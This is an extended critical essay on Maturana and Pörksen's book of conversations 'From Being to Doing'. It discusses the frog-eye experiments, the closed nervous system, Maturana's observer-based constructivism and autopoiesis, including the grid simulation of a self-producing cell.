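# "From Being to Doing": Humberto Maturana's conversations with Bernhard Pörksen on knowing, living and the observer

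## The book and the experiments it looks back on

*From Being to Doing: The Origins of the Biology of Cognition* is a book of conversations between the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) and the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, whose name the English edition spells Poerksen. Maturana revisits his experiments on vision, the theory of life and knowledge he developed after them, and his life in Chile, while Pörksen asks questions and raises objections. Carl-Auer, a Heidelberg publisher, released the German original, *Vom Sein zum Tun*, in 2002. The English translation, by Wolfram Karl Koeck and Alison Rosemary Koeck, followed in 2004, with a second edition in 2011.

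"Biology of cognition" is Maturana's name for his attempt to explain knowing as something living systems do. He asks what has to happen in an organism for anyone to say that it knows something, and he treats this as a biological question. His shortest answer, that "living as a process is a process of cognition", comes from *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), which he wrote with his former student Francisco Varela. He meant this to apply to every organism, including those without a nervous system.

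The theory belongs to constructivism, the family of views on which the knower builds knowledge rather than copying it from an independent reality. Some constructivists leave open whether such a reality exists. Maturana goes further in the first chapter of *Vom Sein zum Tun* (Maturana and Pörksen, 2014, third German edition). He argues that nobody can check a claim against a world independent of whoever makes the claim, so even the assumption that such a world exists has no content.

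### How the book came about

Maturana and Pörksen first met in May 2000, in Maturana's rooms at the University of Chile in Santiago. They agreed on the main topics and began to talk, "quite warily and hesitantly" by Pörksen's account. Then rain flooded half the city, and they saw less of each other than they needed to. They held the conversations that produced the book in Santiago in March 2001. The preface is by Heinz von Foerster, an old friend of Maturana's who worked in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and organisms.

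The contents list in Maturana and Poerksen divides the text into four parts:

| Part | Pages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. The cosmos, an explanation of observing | 25–112 | The observer, objectivity, cognition, closed systems, autopoiesis (Maturana's term for the self-production of living things) and its later career |
| II. Application of a theory | 113–138 | Psychotherapy, education |
| III. History of a theory | 139–194 | Childhood and early research, the return to Chile, the dictatorship, the scientific world |
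| IV. Ethics of a theory | 195 to the end | The "biology of love", social systems, ethics |

The book thus presents Maturana's theory well before his life story. Readers who want to learn about his work before his conclusions can start with Part III, where the frog experiments come up on page 146.

Maturana's replies in the English book are translations of edited speech. Pörksen worked from transcripts and calls the German text his adaptation. The Koecks then translated it, and Maturana, Pörksen and the publisher reworded some passages. It would therefore be unsafe to base an argument on a single word of a reply. But Maturana put his name to the book and wrote two introductions for it, dated January 2002 and April 2004, so it is good evidence of the positions he was willing to hold in public in his seventies. The introductions are the safest source for his exact wording.

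The conversations are weaker as evidence of what happened decades earlier. In his 1980 introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana recalls that his medical students "would always ask" what began when life began and has stayed the same ever since. In the conversation with Pörksen, a chapter of which the online magazine Telepolis published as *The second creation* before the book came out, one student asks the question in 1960, and Maturana tells him to come back in a year. Both versions may be true, though the later one reads more like a polished anecdote.

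The editing lets readers follow the argument, which is the main reason the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville recommends the book. In his review, *Life is a Verb*, he describes Maturana's own prose as "incantatory" and hard to grasp, and reports that Pörksen admitted he too found many of the texts difficult, even *The Tree of Knowledge*, which Maturana and Varela meant for a wide public. Glanville gives Pörksen much of the credit for the clarity of the conversations, but also calls the result a "simplified version". The interview form has a drawback as well. Andrew (2006), in a review also titled *From Being to Doing*, found the views "expressed rather dogmatically", though he thought this perhaps permissible when the whole interview centres on one man.

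### The change of question

Maturana explains the title in his 2004 introduction, where he calls the book "the history of a change of question". He used to ask how a thing is, but came to ask what criterion he uses when he claims that it is as he says. Pörksen describes the same shift as one from the essence of an object to the process that produces it.

Two short dialogues in the 2002 introduction show the difference. In one, a person says that something is a table. Asked how he knows, he says that he sees it, and asked how he can see it, he says that it is there and he is able to see what is there. That last answer assumes that the table exists independently of anyone's seeing it, which is what was in question. In the other dialogue, a person says that an animal is a horse because it has the characteristics of a horse, which he knows from other horses. He says that a horse is an animal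 that people who know horses call a horse. An objector complains that this is circular. Maturana agrees but denies that the circularity is a fault, because it shows what an observer does to validate a distinction. An observer, in his sense, is a human being who makes distinctions in language, including distinctions about himself or herself.

According to the 2004 introduction, three ordinary facts pushed Maturana towards the new question. First, whoever accepts an answer also decides what makes it acceptable, including a scientist who accepts the result of an experiment. Second, people make mistakes, and nobody knows at the time that he is making one. If he did know, Maturana says, he would be lying. An action becomes a mistake afterwards, when the person compares it with another action that he now trusts. Third, things work according to how they are made, so an outside agent can trigger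 a change in a thing, but the thing's structure determines what the change will be. Maturana applies this to people and concludes that nothing external to us can tell us anything about itself.

Maturana's point about mistakes seems to support less than he draws from it. It shows that nobody can certify a claim as final when making it, which most believers in an independent reality would grant. A man who steps on a stair that isn't there does discover his mistake afterwards, by comparing one experience with another, but something other than his own standards of validity made the second experience come out as it did. Andrew makes a similar complaint. He agrees that theories are constructions by an observer, but thinks the world constrains them rather more than Maturana and von Foerster seem to acknowledge. Statistical methods give no access to ultimate reality, but they do protect experimenters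 from their own wishful thinking.

According to the 2002 introduction, a statement is valid wherever the conditions that make it valid are satisfied, and an observer cannot satisfy them by wishing. Maturana therefore does not accept every statement as valid, but he refuses to appeal to a reality behind experience to explain why the conditions are satisfied. His critics think this refusal leaves out the most important part of the explanation.

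### What the frog's eye tells the frog's brain

Maturana came to these questions through laboratory research. He began studying medicine in Chile, left in 1954 to study anatomy in England, and took a doctorate in biology at Harvard in 1958 with an electron-microscope study of the optic nerve in frogs and toads. He then joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Jerome Lettvin was recording electrical signals from the same nerve. In 1960 he returned to the University of Chile, where he taught medical students, worked on vision in birds and founded a laboratory for what he called experimental epistemology. He stayed on after the military coup of 1973. Andrew writes that Maturana had no alternative, and admires his courage in his exchanges with the dictator, Augusto Pinochet.

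Many scientists still know Maturana for a paper that came out of his work at MIT, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). The researchers wanted to find out what a single fibre of the optic nerve responds to. The other two authors were Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, known for their early mathematical work on networks of nerve cells.

Lettvin is listed first, but the order is disputed. Glanville reports that Maturana claims the right to first place, and himself calls Maturana the principal author. The paper credits Maturana, by his initials, with the electron microscopy but does not attribute the other work to individuals. A publication list from Maturana's laboratory, posted on the website Observer Web as *Humberto R. Maturana* (1996), includes four frog papers by the same four men between 1959 and 1961, two with Maturana first and two with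 Lettvin first. The colleagues seem to have taken turns, but the list doesn't show who did most for this paper.

Earlier physiologists had tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. In 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline had found that some fibres fire when a spot appears, some when it disappears, and some at both. Each fibre responds to changes of light in one patch of retina, which he called its receptive field. In 1953 Horace Barlow added that the fibres responding to both events are very sensitive to movement. Most researchers still assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of point-by-point copy of the light falling on it, though the anatomy made this hard to believe. A frog's retina has about a million light receptors and half a million output cells, and each output cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors, which would blur any picture the eye transmitted.

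Lettvin and colleagues therefore supposed instead that the eye itself detects certain patterns of light that matter to the animal. Spots would then be the wrong test, so they decided to show the frog things it might eat, things it might flee from and a range of geometrical shapes, both still and moving. The frog suited them because it does not move its eyes to follow prey and its visual habits are simple. It will starve among motionless food but leap at any moving thing the size of an insect or a worm.

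They laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, where it keeps still, and opened a small flap of bone to reach either the optic nerve or the part of the brain where the nerve ends. They placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across and matt grey inside, in front of the eye. They stuck objects to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them with a large magnet outside, while a fine platinum-tipped electrode picked up the impulses of single fibres. The fibres fell into four groups. The table gives the width of the receptive field in degrees of the frog's view.

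| Group | What makes the fibre fire | Receptive field | Speed of impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detectors | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than its background, moving or at rest | about 2° | 20–50 cm per second |
| Net convexity detectors | A small dark object with a curved outline | about 7° in the case they describe | 20–50 cm per second |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any edge, provided that it moves | about 12° | about 2 m per second |
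| Net dimming detectors | A fall in the light | about 15° | about 10 m per second |

Another small group seemed to have no distinct receptive fields and fired faster the darker it was. The two slow groups outnumbered the two fast ones by thirty to one.

The convexity detectors impressed the experimenters most. Such a fibre responded to a dark object of 3° or less and kept firing if the object stopped inside the field. A tenth of a second of darkness stopped this firing, and it did not resume when the light returned. When the experimenters moved a dark square of 8° through the field, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first, but not if a straight side did. It responded better to jerky movement than to smooth movement. It stayed silent when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved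 a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They admit they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

Brightness mattered little. In several of the tests they cut the light by a factor of about 300 and got nearly the same response. The difference between a square's side and its corner mattered much more. A fibre that only measured the amount of light at a point would have shown the opposite pattern. Because they could record these responses in the optic nerve, much of the sorting must already have taken place in the retina, before any signal reached the brain. In their best-known phrase, the eye speaks to the brain "in a language already highly organized and interpreted".

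They offer the analogy of a man who watches the sky and reports to a weather station in code. He sees patterns of light, but the words in his code stand for kinds of cloud, so anyone who tried to break it by flashing lamps at him would fail.

A second set of recordings, from the brain, supported the grouping. In the optic nerve the fibres are tangled, and neighbours usually come from unrelated parts of the retina. In the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, they separate into four layers, one for each group. Each layer forms a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps are aligned. The experimenters then cut one optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months. The fibres grew back to their old regions and to the correct layers, although at first each point in the tectum received signals from a wider patch of retina than before. So the frog does not seem to learn its categories.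 Lettvin and colleagues call this inborn wiring "the physiological synthetic a priori", borrowing Immanuel Kant's term for knowledge of the world that the mind brings to experience rather than gets from it.

The paper concedes that transitional fibres blurred the line between the contrast and convexity detectors. The brain also sends signals back to the retina. The detectors' names are more doubtful. They describe whichever quality excited a fibre most among the stimuli that the four experimenters thought to try. The frogs lay under a wet cloth and were not hunting, so the link between the convexity detectors and hunting is an inference from what frogs do elsewhere. Barlow, whose results the group had built on, had a similar reservation. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper in which he largely agrees with the ideas of Lettvin and his co-workers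 but does not feel "happy with the names they give their units".

The frog experiments count against the idea that the eye sends the brain a copy, but Maturana did not read the frog paper as the first proof of his constructivism. The experiments still treated the fly as an object outside the frog, with a size and motion of its own that the experimenters controlled by magnet. In his 1980 introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana says that he and Lettvin had assumed an objective reality, independent of the animal, which the animal could perceive and use to compute its behaviour. The word "detector" presupposed such a reality. He kept the assumption when he began to work on pigeons in 1961, and gave it up only after he turned to colour vision in 1964.

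## The closed nervous system and the observer

Colour vision seemed a good test for the method that had worked on frogs, because an experimenter can control the mixture of wavelengths that reaches an eye. Maturana could show pigeons light of known composition and search their visual pathway for cells whose activity followed it. According to Andrew, he found no units that responded to the components of colour.

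Maturana then stopped trying to match activity in the retina to the physical composition of the light and compared it instead with the names people give to the colours they see, as he recalls in the 1980 introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. Pigeons do not name colours, and the paper he published in 1968 with Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk concerns the primate retina. They concluded that relations of activity among retinal cells could generate the whole range of colours a human observer distinguishes. Maturana considered the result fundamental, though he admitted that hardly anyone knew the article.

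Maturana and Varela use coloured shadows in *The Tree of Knowledge*, and the example shows why colour names might match activity in the visual system better than wavelengths do. When a white lamp and a red lamp shine on a white wall, a hand that blocks only the red light casts a shadow lit by the white lamp alone. The shadow would look white by itself, but it looks bluish green beside the pink of the surrounding wall. A viewer may give the shadow and a turquoise tile the same colour name, although an instrument finds an excess of blue or green wavelengths only in the light from the tile. Cells in the visual system respond to differences between neighbouring areas, and the shadow and the tile can produce similar differences from quite different light.

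### From colour to a closed network

In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) extends this to the whole nervous system. A cell can enter the same state in many different circumstances, so nobody can assign its activity to one particular event outside the animal. A nerve cell has access only to the relative activity of other cells, and it can produce only more activity of the same sort. Muscle contractions also lead back to neural activity, because they move the body and the movement changes the activity of the sense organs. Neural activity therefore leads only to further neural activity, which is what Maturana means by a closed nervous system.

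Maturana concludes that, inside a closed nervous system, a state that began at the eye does not differ in kind from one that began in the brain. In 1970 he qualified this by saying that accompanying events, the location of the activity or the consequences of acting on it may reveal where a state came from.

Physical events still affect the network. When a cat looks at a bird, light changes the receptors in the cat's eyes, and the relations among the active receptors change the cat. An observer who sees both animals can correctly describe the cat as reacting to the bird. Maturana objects only when the observer places this view of both inside the cat, as a picture of the bird in its brain.

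The closed network is a special case of structure determinism, the principle that outside events trigger changes but do not determine them. Proulx (2008) repeats an example from Maturana and Varela in *Some Differences between Maturana and Varela's Theory of Cognition and Constructivism*. A car that hits a tree is wrecked but an army tank is not, so the tree alone cannot account for the damage.

Structure here means the components and relations that make up a particular thing at a given moment. Organisation means the relations that must hold for it to be a thing of its kind. A carpenter who sands a table or replaces a leg changes its structure, but it stays a table as long as the top and legs are in the right relation. If he saws it into firewood, he destroys its organisation. A living thing changes its structure all the time and lives as long as it keeps its organisation.

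If surroundings never instruct an animal, its good fit with them needs explaining, and *Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela* gives structural coupling as Maturana's answer. Two systems, or a system and its surroundings, repeatedly trigger changes in each other. Each changes according to its own structure, and the changes come to match as long as neither disintegrates. Proulx stresses that this runs in both directions, so a species alters its environment as well as adapting to it. But much of the explanation depends on the condition that neither disintegrates, because animals whose changes do not match their surroundings die, and the surroundings help determine which animals those are.

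### Does a closed network carry information?

The colour research shows that no simple list pairs wavelengths with colour names, but this does not imply that the nervous system carries no information about the world.

Suppose four kinds of light occur equally often, and an eye responds one way to two of them and another way to the other two. The response narrows the possibilities from four to two, which reduces the uncertainty from two bits to one. It therefore supplies one bit of information about the light, although it never identifies the exact kind. It would supply no information only if the probability of each response were the same for every kind of light, and Maturana's failure with the pigeons did not come close to showing this.

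The eye may also be responding to something other than wavelength. A sheet of paper looks white both at noon and under a yellow lamp, although it sends different light to the eye. The paper still reflects all wavelengths about equally, and a visual system can detect this by comparing neighbouring surfaces. The shadow experiment uses two lamps arranged so that this normally reliable comparison gives a strange result.

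Structure determinism does not make the inference valid. A thermometer's structure determines how far its liquid rises when the room warms up, which is why people can read the temperature from it. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana grants the connection that such a reading needs. He holds that whenever a relation recurs at the sensory surface, the same state of relative activity recurs in the neurons next to it, and that the relation depends partly on the organism and partly on "the properties of the universe" that match it. He does deny, reasonably, that these states describe the environment in the terms an observer would use.

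In the same essay, Maturana compares a living system to a pilot who lands in the dark by keeping his instrument readings within limits, and who is bewildered when his friends congratulate him. The comparison shows the difficulty, because although the pilot need not picture the runway, he would have crashed if the altimeter had not varied with his height.

Colour research can also support a milder conclusion, which Varela helped to draw. In *Ways of coloring*, Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992) compared colour vision across species and rejected both the view that colour is in the object and the view that it is in the head. On their account, vision guides an animal's activity in an environment that this activity largely determines. The animal therefore helps determine what there is for it to see, but the environment remains part of the explanation.

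Andrew found Maturana's turn surprising in an experimental biologist who had taken part in the frog study. He finds the pigeon result interesting and compares it with Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall's finding that the nervous system has no specific pain fibres, but he calls a shift of attention to autopoiesis "a strange reaction". This is a little unfair, since Maturana was already asking what defines a living thing, for the sake of his medical students, before he took up colour. The turn did distance him from his old allies, however. Andrew reports that Maturana's approach seems to exclude approaches that put more emphasis on communication, so Maturana finds little common ground with McCulloch and Pitts, his co-authors on the frog paper, and even less with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT. McCulloch and Pitts had treated nerve cells as elements that compute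 with signals, and it is unclear what the computing is for if signals carry nothing about the world.

### "Anything said is said by an observer"

Pörksen opens the conversations with this sentence from *Biology of Cognition*, which he considers central to all of Maturana's work. The argument that Maturana and Pörksen develop from it can be set out as follows:

1. Whatever anyone says, somebody says it.
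2. A claim about reality is something said, and it depends on a distinction that the speaker makes in language.
3. So nobody can compare a claim with a reality that no one has distinguished.
4. So the idea of such a reality has no content.
5. So only what someone distinguishes exists, and without the observer there is nothing.

The first step is a truism. In *Autopoiesis, structural coupling and cognition*, an essay on the history of his concepts, Maturana concedes that his notions look obvious once stated, and asks the reader to attend to their consequences. Andrew accepts the sentence too, but notices that it uses "observer" where "speaker" would do. An observer has to observe something, so the word already admits some influence from outside.

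For the second step, Maturana describes a party where somebody touches your shoulder. You turn round and find a friend you haven't seen for years, who seems to have come from nowhere. You ask who invited him and how he lives now, and the answers give a background in which his appearance makes sense. On this view, when you distinguish a thing, you also bring up the setting it belongs to.

The third step rests largely on his account of mistakes. *Reality* (Maturana, 1988) gives the example of a trout that leaps at a feathered hook just as it would at a fly. The leap becomes a mistake only once the hook has caught the trout. Maturana thinks people are in the same position. In his view, a later experience exposes an illusion, but they could classify that experience only by comparing it with a third. He thinks agreement does not help, since a group cannot make a distinction that none of its members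 can make. This goes further than the 1970 essay, which made an exception for states whose consequences reveal their origin. It also assumes that several checks together are no better than one. A person who sees a fly, touches it and watches it lay eggs could still be wrong, but he has much better grounds than the trout had.

Many philosophers would still accept the third step. The fourth also needs the premise that an idea nobody can check is meaningless, which Maturana asserts more than he argues for. The question of how many leaves fell last night in a forest where nobody was walking makes sense, even though nobody will ever know the answer.

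Maturana's wording shifts at the fifth step. He first explains that if the observer vanished, the world known to us would vanish too, because nobody would be left to perceive, speak or explain. That is true and hardly controversial. A few pages later he says that only what is distinguished exists. He is not part of the glass on the table, he says, but that entity would not exist if no one marked it off from its surroundings. This claim is much stronger, and the first one does not support it.

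The same distinction applies to the two dialogues in the 2002 introduction. Maturana is right to challenge the man who says he sees a table because it is there. The horse dialogue explains how speakers justify using a word, but a mare's ability to foal does not depend on anyone having a word for her.

### Pörksen's objections

Pörksen is uneasy that the sentence about the observer seems impossible to refute, and he asks what could refute it. Maturana replies that only God could, because God is everything and so could speak of everything without observing it, which human beings cannot do. When Pörksen brings up Protagoras, for whom man was the measure of all things, Maturana says he would go further and call the observer the source of everything. The reply about God is good enough for the first step of the argument, since nobody should expect to refute a truism, but it is a poor defence of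 the last step, which is supposed to tell us something new.

Pörksen then asks whether "without the observer there is nothing" is a new truth of the sort Maturana says nobody can possess. Maturana answers that he is proposing a subject for research and a way of dealing with it. He says that any reference to truth or reality requires language, and that even someone who believes he has reached pure consciousness through meditation needs language to think about that state. Pörksen asks whether we are then trapped in language. Maturana dislikes the image because a prison has an outside and language does not. He compares the question to asking whether we can leave the universe, which comes along wherever we go. Starting from the observer is unobjectionable as a research programme, but the programme doesn't need the claim that nothing exists without the observer, and Maturana does not withdraw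 that claim.

Kant, the obvious rival here, distinguished the world of appearances, which we can know, from the thing in itself, which we cannot. Maturana asks how anyone could know that the thing in itself exists if it is unknowable. The question is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says the thing in itself doesn't exist. Maturana seems to recognize this when he says that he makes no ontological assumption, meaning no assumption about what exists, and that whatever exists independently of the observer is a matter of belief. Yet on the previous page he calls the assumption of an independent reality fundamentally nonsensical, and it is hard to see how something nonsensical could also be a matter of belief.

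Pörksen also raises solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. If every perception goes back to an observer's distinctions, perhaps other people are the fantasies of a lonely consciousness. Maturana and Varela had rejected this view in *The Tree of Knowledge*, arguing that a solipsist cannot explain why organisms fit their surroundings so well. In *Biology of Cognition*, the observer is a living human being who speaks to another observer, although the other may be himself. Maturana is clearly not a solipsist, but the argument from fit assumes that there are surroundings for organisms to fit, and he does not allow others to make that kind of assumption.

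Maturana's best reply concerns the word "observer". Pörksen suggests "participant" instead, because observing implies distance and neutrality, while Maturana wants to show that people are bound up with the world they describe. Maturana refuses. The table, the chairs and his own scarf seem to exist apart from him, and his inquiry starts from that experience and tries to explain it. Calling him a participant would assume from the start a connection that the inquiry reaches only later.

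### Among the constructivists

In *Distinguishing the Observer*, the philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990) reads Maturana as an ally who reached constructivism by a different route from his own, which ran through the ancient sceptics, Vico, Kant and Jean Piaget. He equates Maturana's "operational effectiveness" with his own term "viability", which means that knowledge is good if it works within experience and need not match anything beyond it. He rewrites Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as "by distinguishing, I create myself as observer". Von Glasersfeld says that he needed more than a decade to understand how the observer could arise from the biology, and he still finds nothing in Maturana about where consciousness comes from.

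Von Glasersfeld also defends Maturana against the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth. Roth argues that a theory may start from the observer and work towards biology, or start from an objective biology and work towards the observer, but contradicts itself if it does both. Von Glasersfeld answers that a circular theory has no beginning. He compares it to walking in fog on a glacier and coming upon one's own footprints. On this reading, everything, including the brain, is a product of distinctions.

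That makes the theory consistent, but if pigeons and neurons are themselves an observer's distinctions, experiments on them cannot prove to a realist that he has no access to the world. Von Glasersfeld more or less accepts this, since he thinks the sceptics had already refuted the belief in such access "without biology or autopoiesis". He also thinks consistency is not enough, because Leibniz's philosophy was consistent too and never became a usable view of the world. Blanco (2005), in *El Constructivismo Biológico*, more harshly accuses Maturana, von Glasersfeld and others of keeping the metaphysics of the realism they oppose.

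Maturana calls his position "objectivity in parentheses". Unlike von Glasersfeld's viability, it includes a distinction between two ways of accepting an explanation, which he describes in *Reality*. In the first, objectivity without parentheses, people take their ability to know for granted and appeal to things that exist whatever anyone does. There can then be only one reality, whoever disagrees about it is wrong, and "a claim of knowledge is a demand for obedience". In the second, objectivity in parentheses, people ask how their ability to know arises from their biology and stop appealing to independent things. Different operations of distinction then bring forth different realities. Measuring mass, distance and time, for instance, brings forth the physical one. Maturana calls all these realities equally legitimate, though not equally desirable, and holds that every statement is valid in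 some domain and none is intrinsically false.

This works well for people who ask different questions, such as a chemist and a restorer, who can both be right about a painting. It works less well when two engineers use the same methods but disagree about whether a bridge will carry a lorry. They share a domain, and driving the lorry across will show which of them is wrong.

Writers disagree about whether Maturana is a constructivist. Pörksen, in *Consequence Theory of Truth*, counts him as one, and says that constructivists do not deny an external world, only unconditional access to it. Maturana fits this broad definition, but his claims in the conversations go further. Proulx thinks the label is wrong, because constructivists such as von Glasersfeld hold that people build subjective knowledge and cannot check it against a reality beyond experience, whereas for Maturana and Varela living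 things bring forth a world by living in it. Proulx proposes "bring forthists" instead. The organisers of a 1988 conference, whose workbook is the American Society for Cybernetics' *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988), also presented Maturana and von Glasersfeld as separate viewpoints. Maturana's two introductions to *From Being to Doing* do not use the word "constructivism", but describe a "metaphysics of the arising reality", in which the world we live in arises with what we do.

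### Method and responsibility

Andrew's defence of statistical methods reflects a wider complaint that discussions of this kind fail to separate the aim of being as objective as possible from what he calls "extreme objectivism", the belief that one can describe ultimate reality. Maturana's two paths leave no obvious place for a scientist who tries to be objective without holding that belief, claiming privileged access to anything or demanding obedience. She hides from herself which animals received the drug because she knows she would like it to work.

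Andrew also objects to the claim by Maturana and von Foerster that observers should take responsibility for their views, and that trying to be objective is a way of shirking it. He cannot make sense of this without knowing to whom, or to what, the responsibility is owed. In the book, Maturana discusses responsibility in a social setting, where it means considering how one's actions affect other people. Andrew points out that applying this to science would mean editing findings to suit their political and social effects, and he is sure that neither man intended that.

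Part of an answer appears in *Reality*, where Maturana complains that people who appeal to an independent reality can dismiss an opponent and blame the dismissal on the facts. On that reading, they are responsible to the person they are arguing with. Pörksen links this concern to history, noting that the founders of constructivism had all suffered under dictators who enforced dogmatic truths. Andrew does not think this history removes the problem. A duty to one's opponent governs how a scientist conducts a dispute, but it doesn't help her decide which side the evidence supports.

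## Autopoiesis, and why a computer is not alive

Maturana's account of the closed nervous system takes organisms for granted. In chapter I.6 of the conversations, which Telepolis published in English, he and Pörksen discuss what makes something an organism. Maturana's answer is autopoiesis, or self-production. He traces his interest in the question to his childhood illnesses.

Maturana fell ill with tuberculosis several times as a boy. At fourteen he wrote a poem about the difference between a corpse and a rock. The corpse had once been alive, so he decided that being alive was not a property of matter, and wondered what it could be if one could lose it. In 1949 he was ill again, in a mountain sanatorium under orders to do nothing, but he secretly read Julian Huxley's *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis*, which described evolutionary progress as growing independence from the environment, with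 human beings furthest ahead. Maturana depended on his surroundings for everything, and was sure Huxley had to be wrong.

Maturana's conclusion doesn't depend on one patient's helplessness, which is weak evidence about the long run of evolution. He decided that a living thing has no purpose except to be what it is, and that whatever happens to it has to do with itself. For example, if he steps on a dog's tail, the dog bites him because it wants to avoid pain.

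Maturana had to be more exact when the student asked him in 1960 what began when life began. He could not answer without knowing what kind of system a living thing is. In *Autopoiesis, structural coupling and cognition* he says that he therefore had to create a living system, "either conceptually or practically".

Maturana found the usual scientific answers unhelpful. Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, sorts them into two groups. Some list the materials of living things and the reactions these undergo, while others list what living things typically do, such as grow, reproduce and respond to stimuli. Maturana objected that only someone who already knows what life is can tell when such a list is complete. He wanted a form of organisation that all living things share, whatever their particular parts.

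The idea came to Maturana in 1963, in the laboratory of a microbiologist friend named Guillermo. Biologists then held that information travels from the nucleus of a cell to the cytoplasm, the material around it. The two men wondered whether it might also travel back, and designed experiments but never ran them. One day Maturana drew a circle on the blackboard in which DNA helps make proteins, and proteins, as enzymes, help make DNA. He saw in this circle what makes living systems separate and autonomous. The circle was not evidence that information travels back to the nucleus, because an enzyme can help copy DNA without determining its sequence.

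Maturana had been calling living things self-referential systems, but he wanted a name that described processes, and "reference" suggested a relation between elements. "Circular systems" was clumsy. Around 1970 he talked to his friend José Maria Bulnes, who had written a doctoral thesis on Don Quixote. Quixote has to choose between *praxis*, living as a knight errant, and *poiesis*, producing novels about knights errant, and he chooses praxis. Maturana put the Greek for "self" in front of *poiesis* to form *autopoiesis*.

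### The definition

Maturana defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce molecules. Those molecules interact in ways that produce the same network again and determine its boundary.

A cell is the standard example of autopoiesis. It takes in nutrients, and its enzymes turn them into other molecules, including new enzymes and the molecules of the membrane. The membrane holds these molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. Without it, Maturana says, everything would dissolve into "some sort of molecular slime". Pörksen suggests that the producer and the product have become indistinguishable. Maturana prefers to say, more strictly, that the membrane's molecules take part in the cell's processes, which in turn generate those molecules. Matter constantly passes in and out of the cell, so it is open in that respect, but it is closed in the sense that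 the processes that build it depend on one another.

The boundary matters because some non-living chemistry comes close to autopoiesis. Molecules in a test tube can speed up one another's production, which chemists call collective autocatalysis. But the test tube holds them together, and they did not make it. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, therefore describes autopoiesis roughly as collective autocatalysis "plus spatial individuation".

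Pörksen asks how anyone could prove that autopoiesis is the criterion of life. Maturana answers that one would have to show that autopoiesis gives rise, directly or indirectly, to all the features of living things, "known and unknown". This is hard to reconcile with his objection to lists, since nobody can check unknown features either. In practice, biologists have to test his definition as they would test a list, against things they already recognise as living.

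A better argument for the definition is the one that *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) applies to reproduction. A unit must exist before it can be reproduced, so reproduction cannot be part of what makes it alive. The definition therefore correctly counts a mule as alive, even though mules are sterile.

### Cells, bakers and coffee makers

Maturana calls a cell a first-order autopoietic system and a many-celled organism, such as a human being, a second-order one. Pörksen finds the first idea convincing but not the second, because people produce things other than themselves, such as houses, bread and sweaters. Maturana agrees that one can describe a person as a producer of bread, but in that description it hardly matters that the baker is alive, since a machine that made the same bread could replace her. This answers the objection about bread, but Maturana does not explain how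 a human being can produce itself, which Pörksen had also asked. The fact that a body's cells produce themselves does not by itself show that the whole body does.

The change of perspective does not work in the other direction. Maturana says that he and Pörksen cannot simply regard the microphone recording them as autopoietic, however tempted they might be. Only children do that, when they play. If he called the microphone a living system, Pörksen would ask how its autopoiesis worked, and Maturana would have no satisfactory explanation.

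That is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that only what an observer distinguishes exists. An observer can describe the baker either way because she makes bread and is also alive, but nobody can describe the microphone as producing itself, because it does not make its own parts. Maturana presents the obstacle as the lack of an explanation, but we lack one because of how microphones work.

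Cars and computers are allopoietic systems, which means they produce something other than themselves. A car moves people and a computer performs calculations, but neither builds its own components. Maturana adds that the purpose of such systems is external to them. An external purpose can't be what makes a system allopoietic, though, because a farmer keeps a cow for milk and the cow still produces itself. Maturana says that "allopoietic" is not an insult, and that he could not live the life he wants without his car and computer.

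Pörksen then asks whether autonomy is the central feature of living systems. A waiter may ignore a customer who shouts for coffee. A coffee maker, which Pörksen classes as allopoietic, does not respond to requests at all and works only once somebody has put in a filter and water and switched it on. Both seem to follow their own rules. Maturana answers that many autonomous systems are not alive, and that autopoiesis is the particular way in which living systems are autonomous.

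Maturana had used "autonomous" more narrowly in 1974, when he, Varela and Uribe called allopoietic systems "by constitution non-autonomous" because their operation does not keep them in existence. A coffee maker can stand unused in a cupboard for years and remain a coffee maker, but a cell disintegrates if its network of production breaks down. In the conversation, "autonomous" seems to mean little more than working according to one's own structure. Under Maturana's principle of structure determinism, everything works that way, including a stone, so autonomy in this sense cannot distinguish living things from nonliving ones.

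### The cell on the grid

Pörksen's most serious objection concerns a computer model that Maturana himself helped to design. Varela, Maturana and Uribe wanted to show autopoiesis at work in something simpler than any known organism. Their model is a flat grid filled with units of substrate, the raw material, and one or more catalysts. These move about at random under a few rules:

1. When two neighbouring units of substrate lie beside a catalyst, they can combine into a link.
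2. Links can bond to one another and form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
3. Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links cannot.
4. Every link has the same small chance of disintegrating at each step, whether or not it is part of a chain.

Suppose a ring closes around a catalyst. Substrate drifts in, and the catalyst turns it into new links that cannot get out. When a link in the ring decays, one of the free links can drift into the gap and fill it. The ring thus maintains the conditions that produce its own replacement parts. It needs roughly ten links to enclose any space, and it survives only if the chance of decay is below about one in a hundred per step.

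Varela, Maturana and Uribe state that these rings satisfy the autopoietic organisation, and that this organisation is enough to give a system the characteristic behaviour of a living one. Together the two claims suggest that the rings are alive, which Maturana does not believe.

The objection is clearer in the German text Pörksen published in the magazine *Gegenworte* in autumn 2002, where the critics argue that the simulation has the features of an autopoietic system but is obviously not alive. In the English version, the simulation "may possess the features of a living system". That objection is weaker, because something can share features with living systems without meeting the definition.

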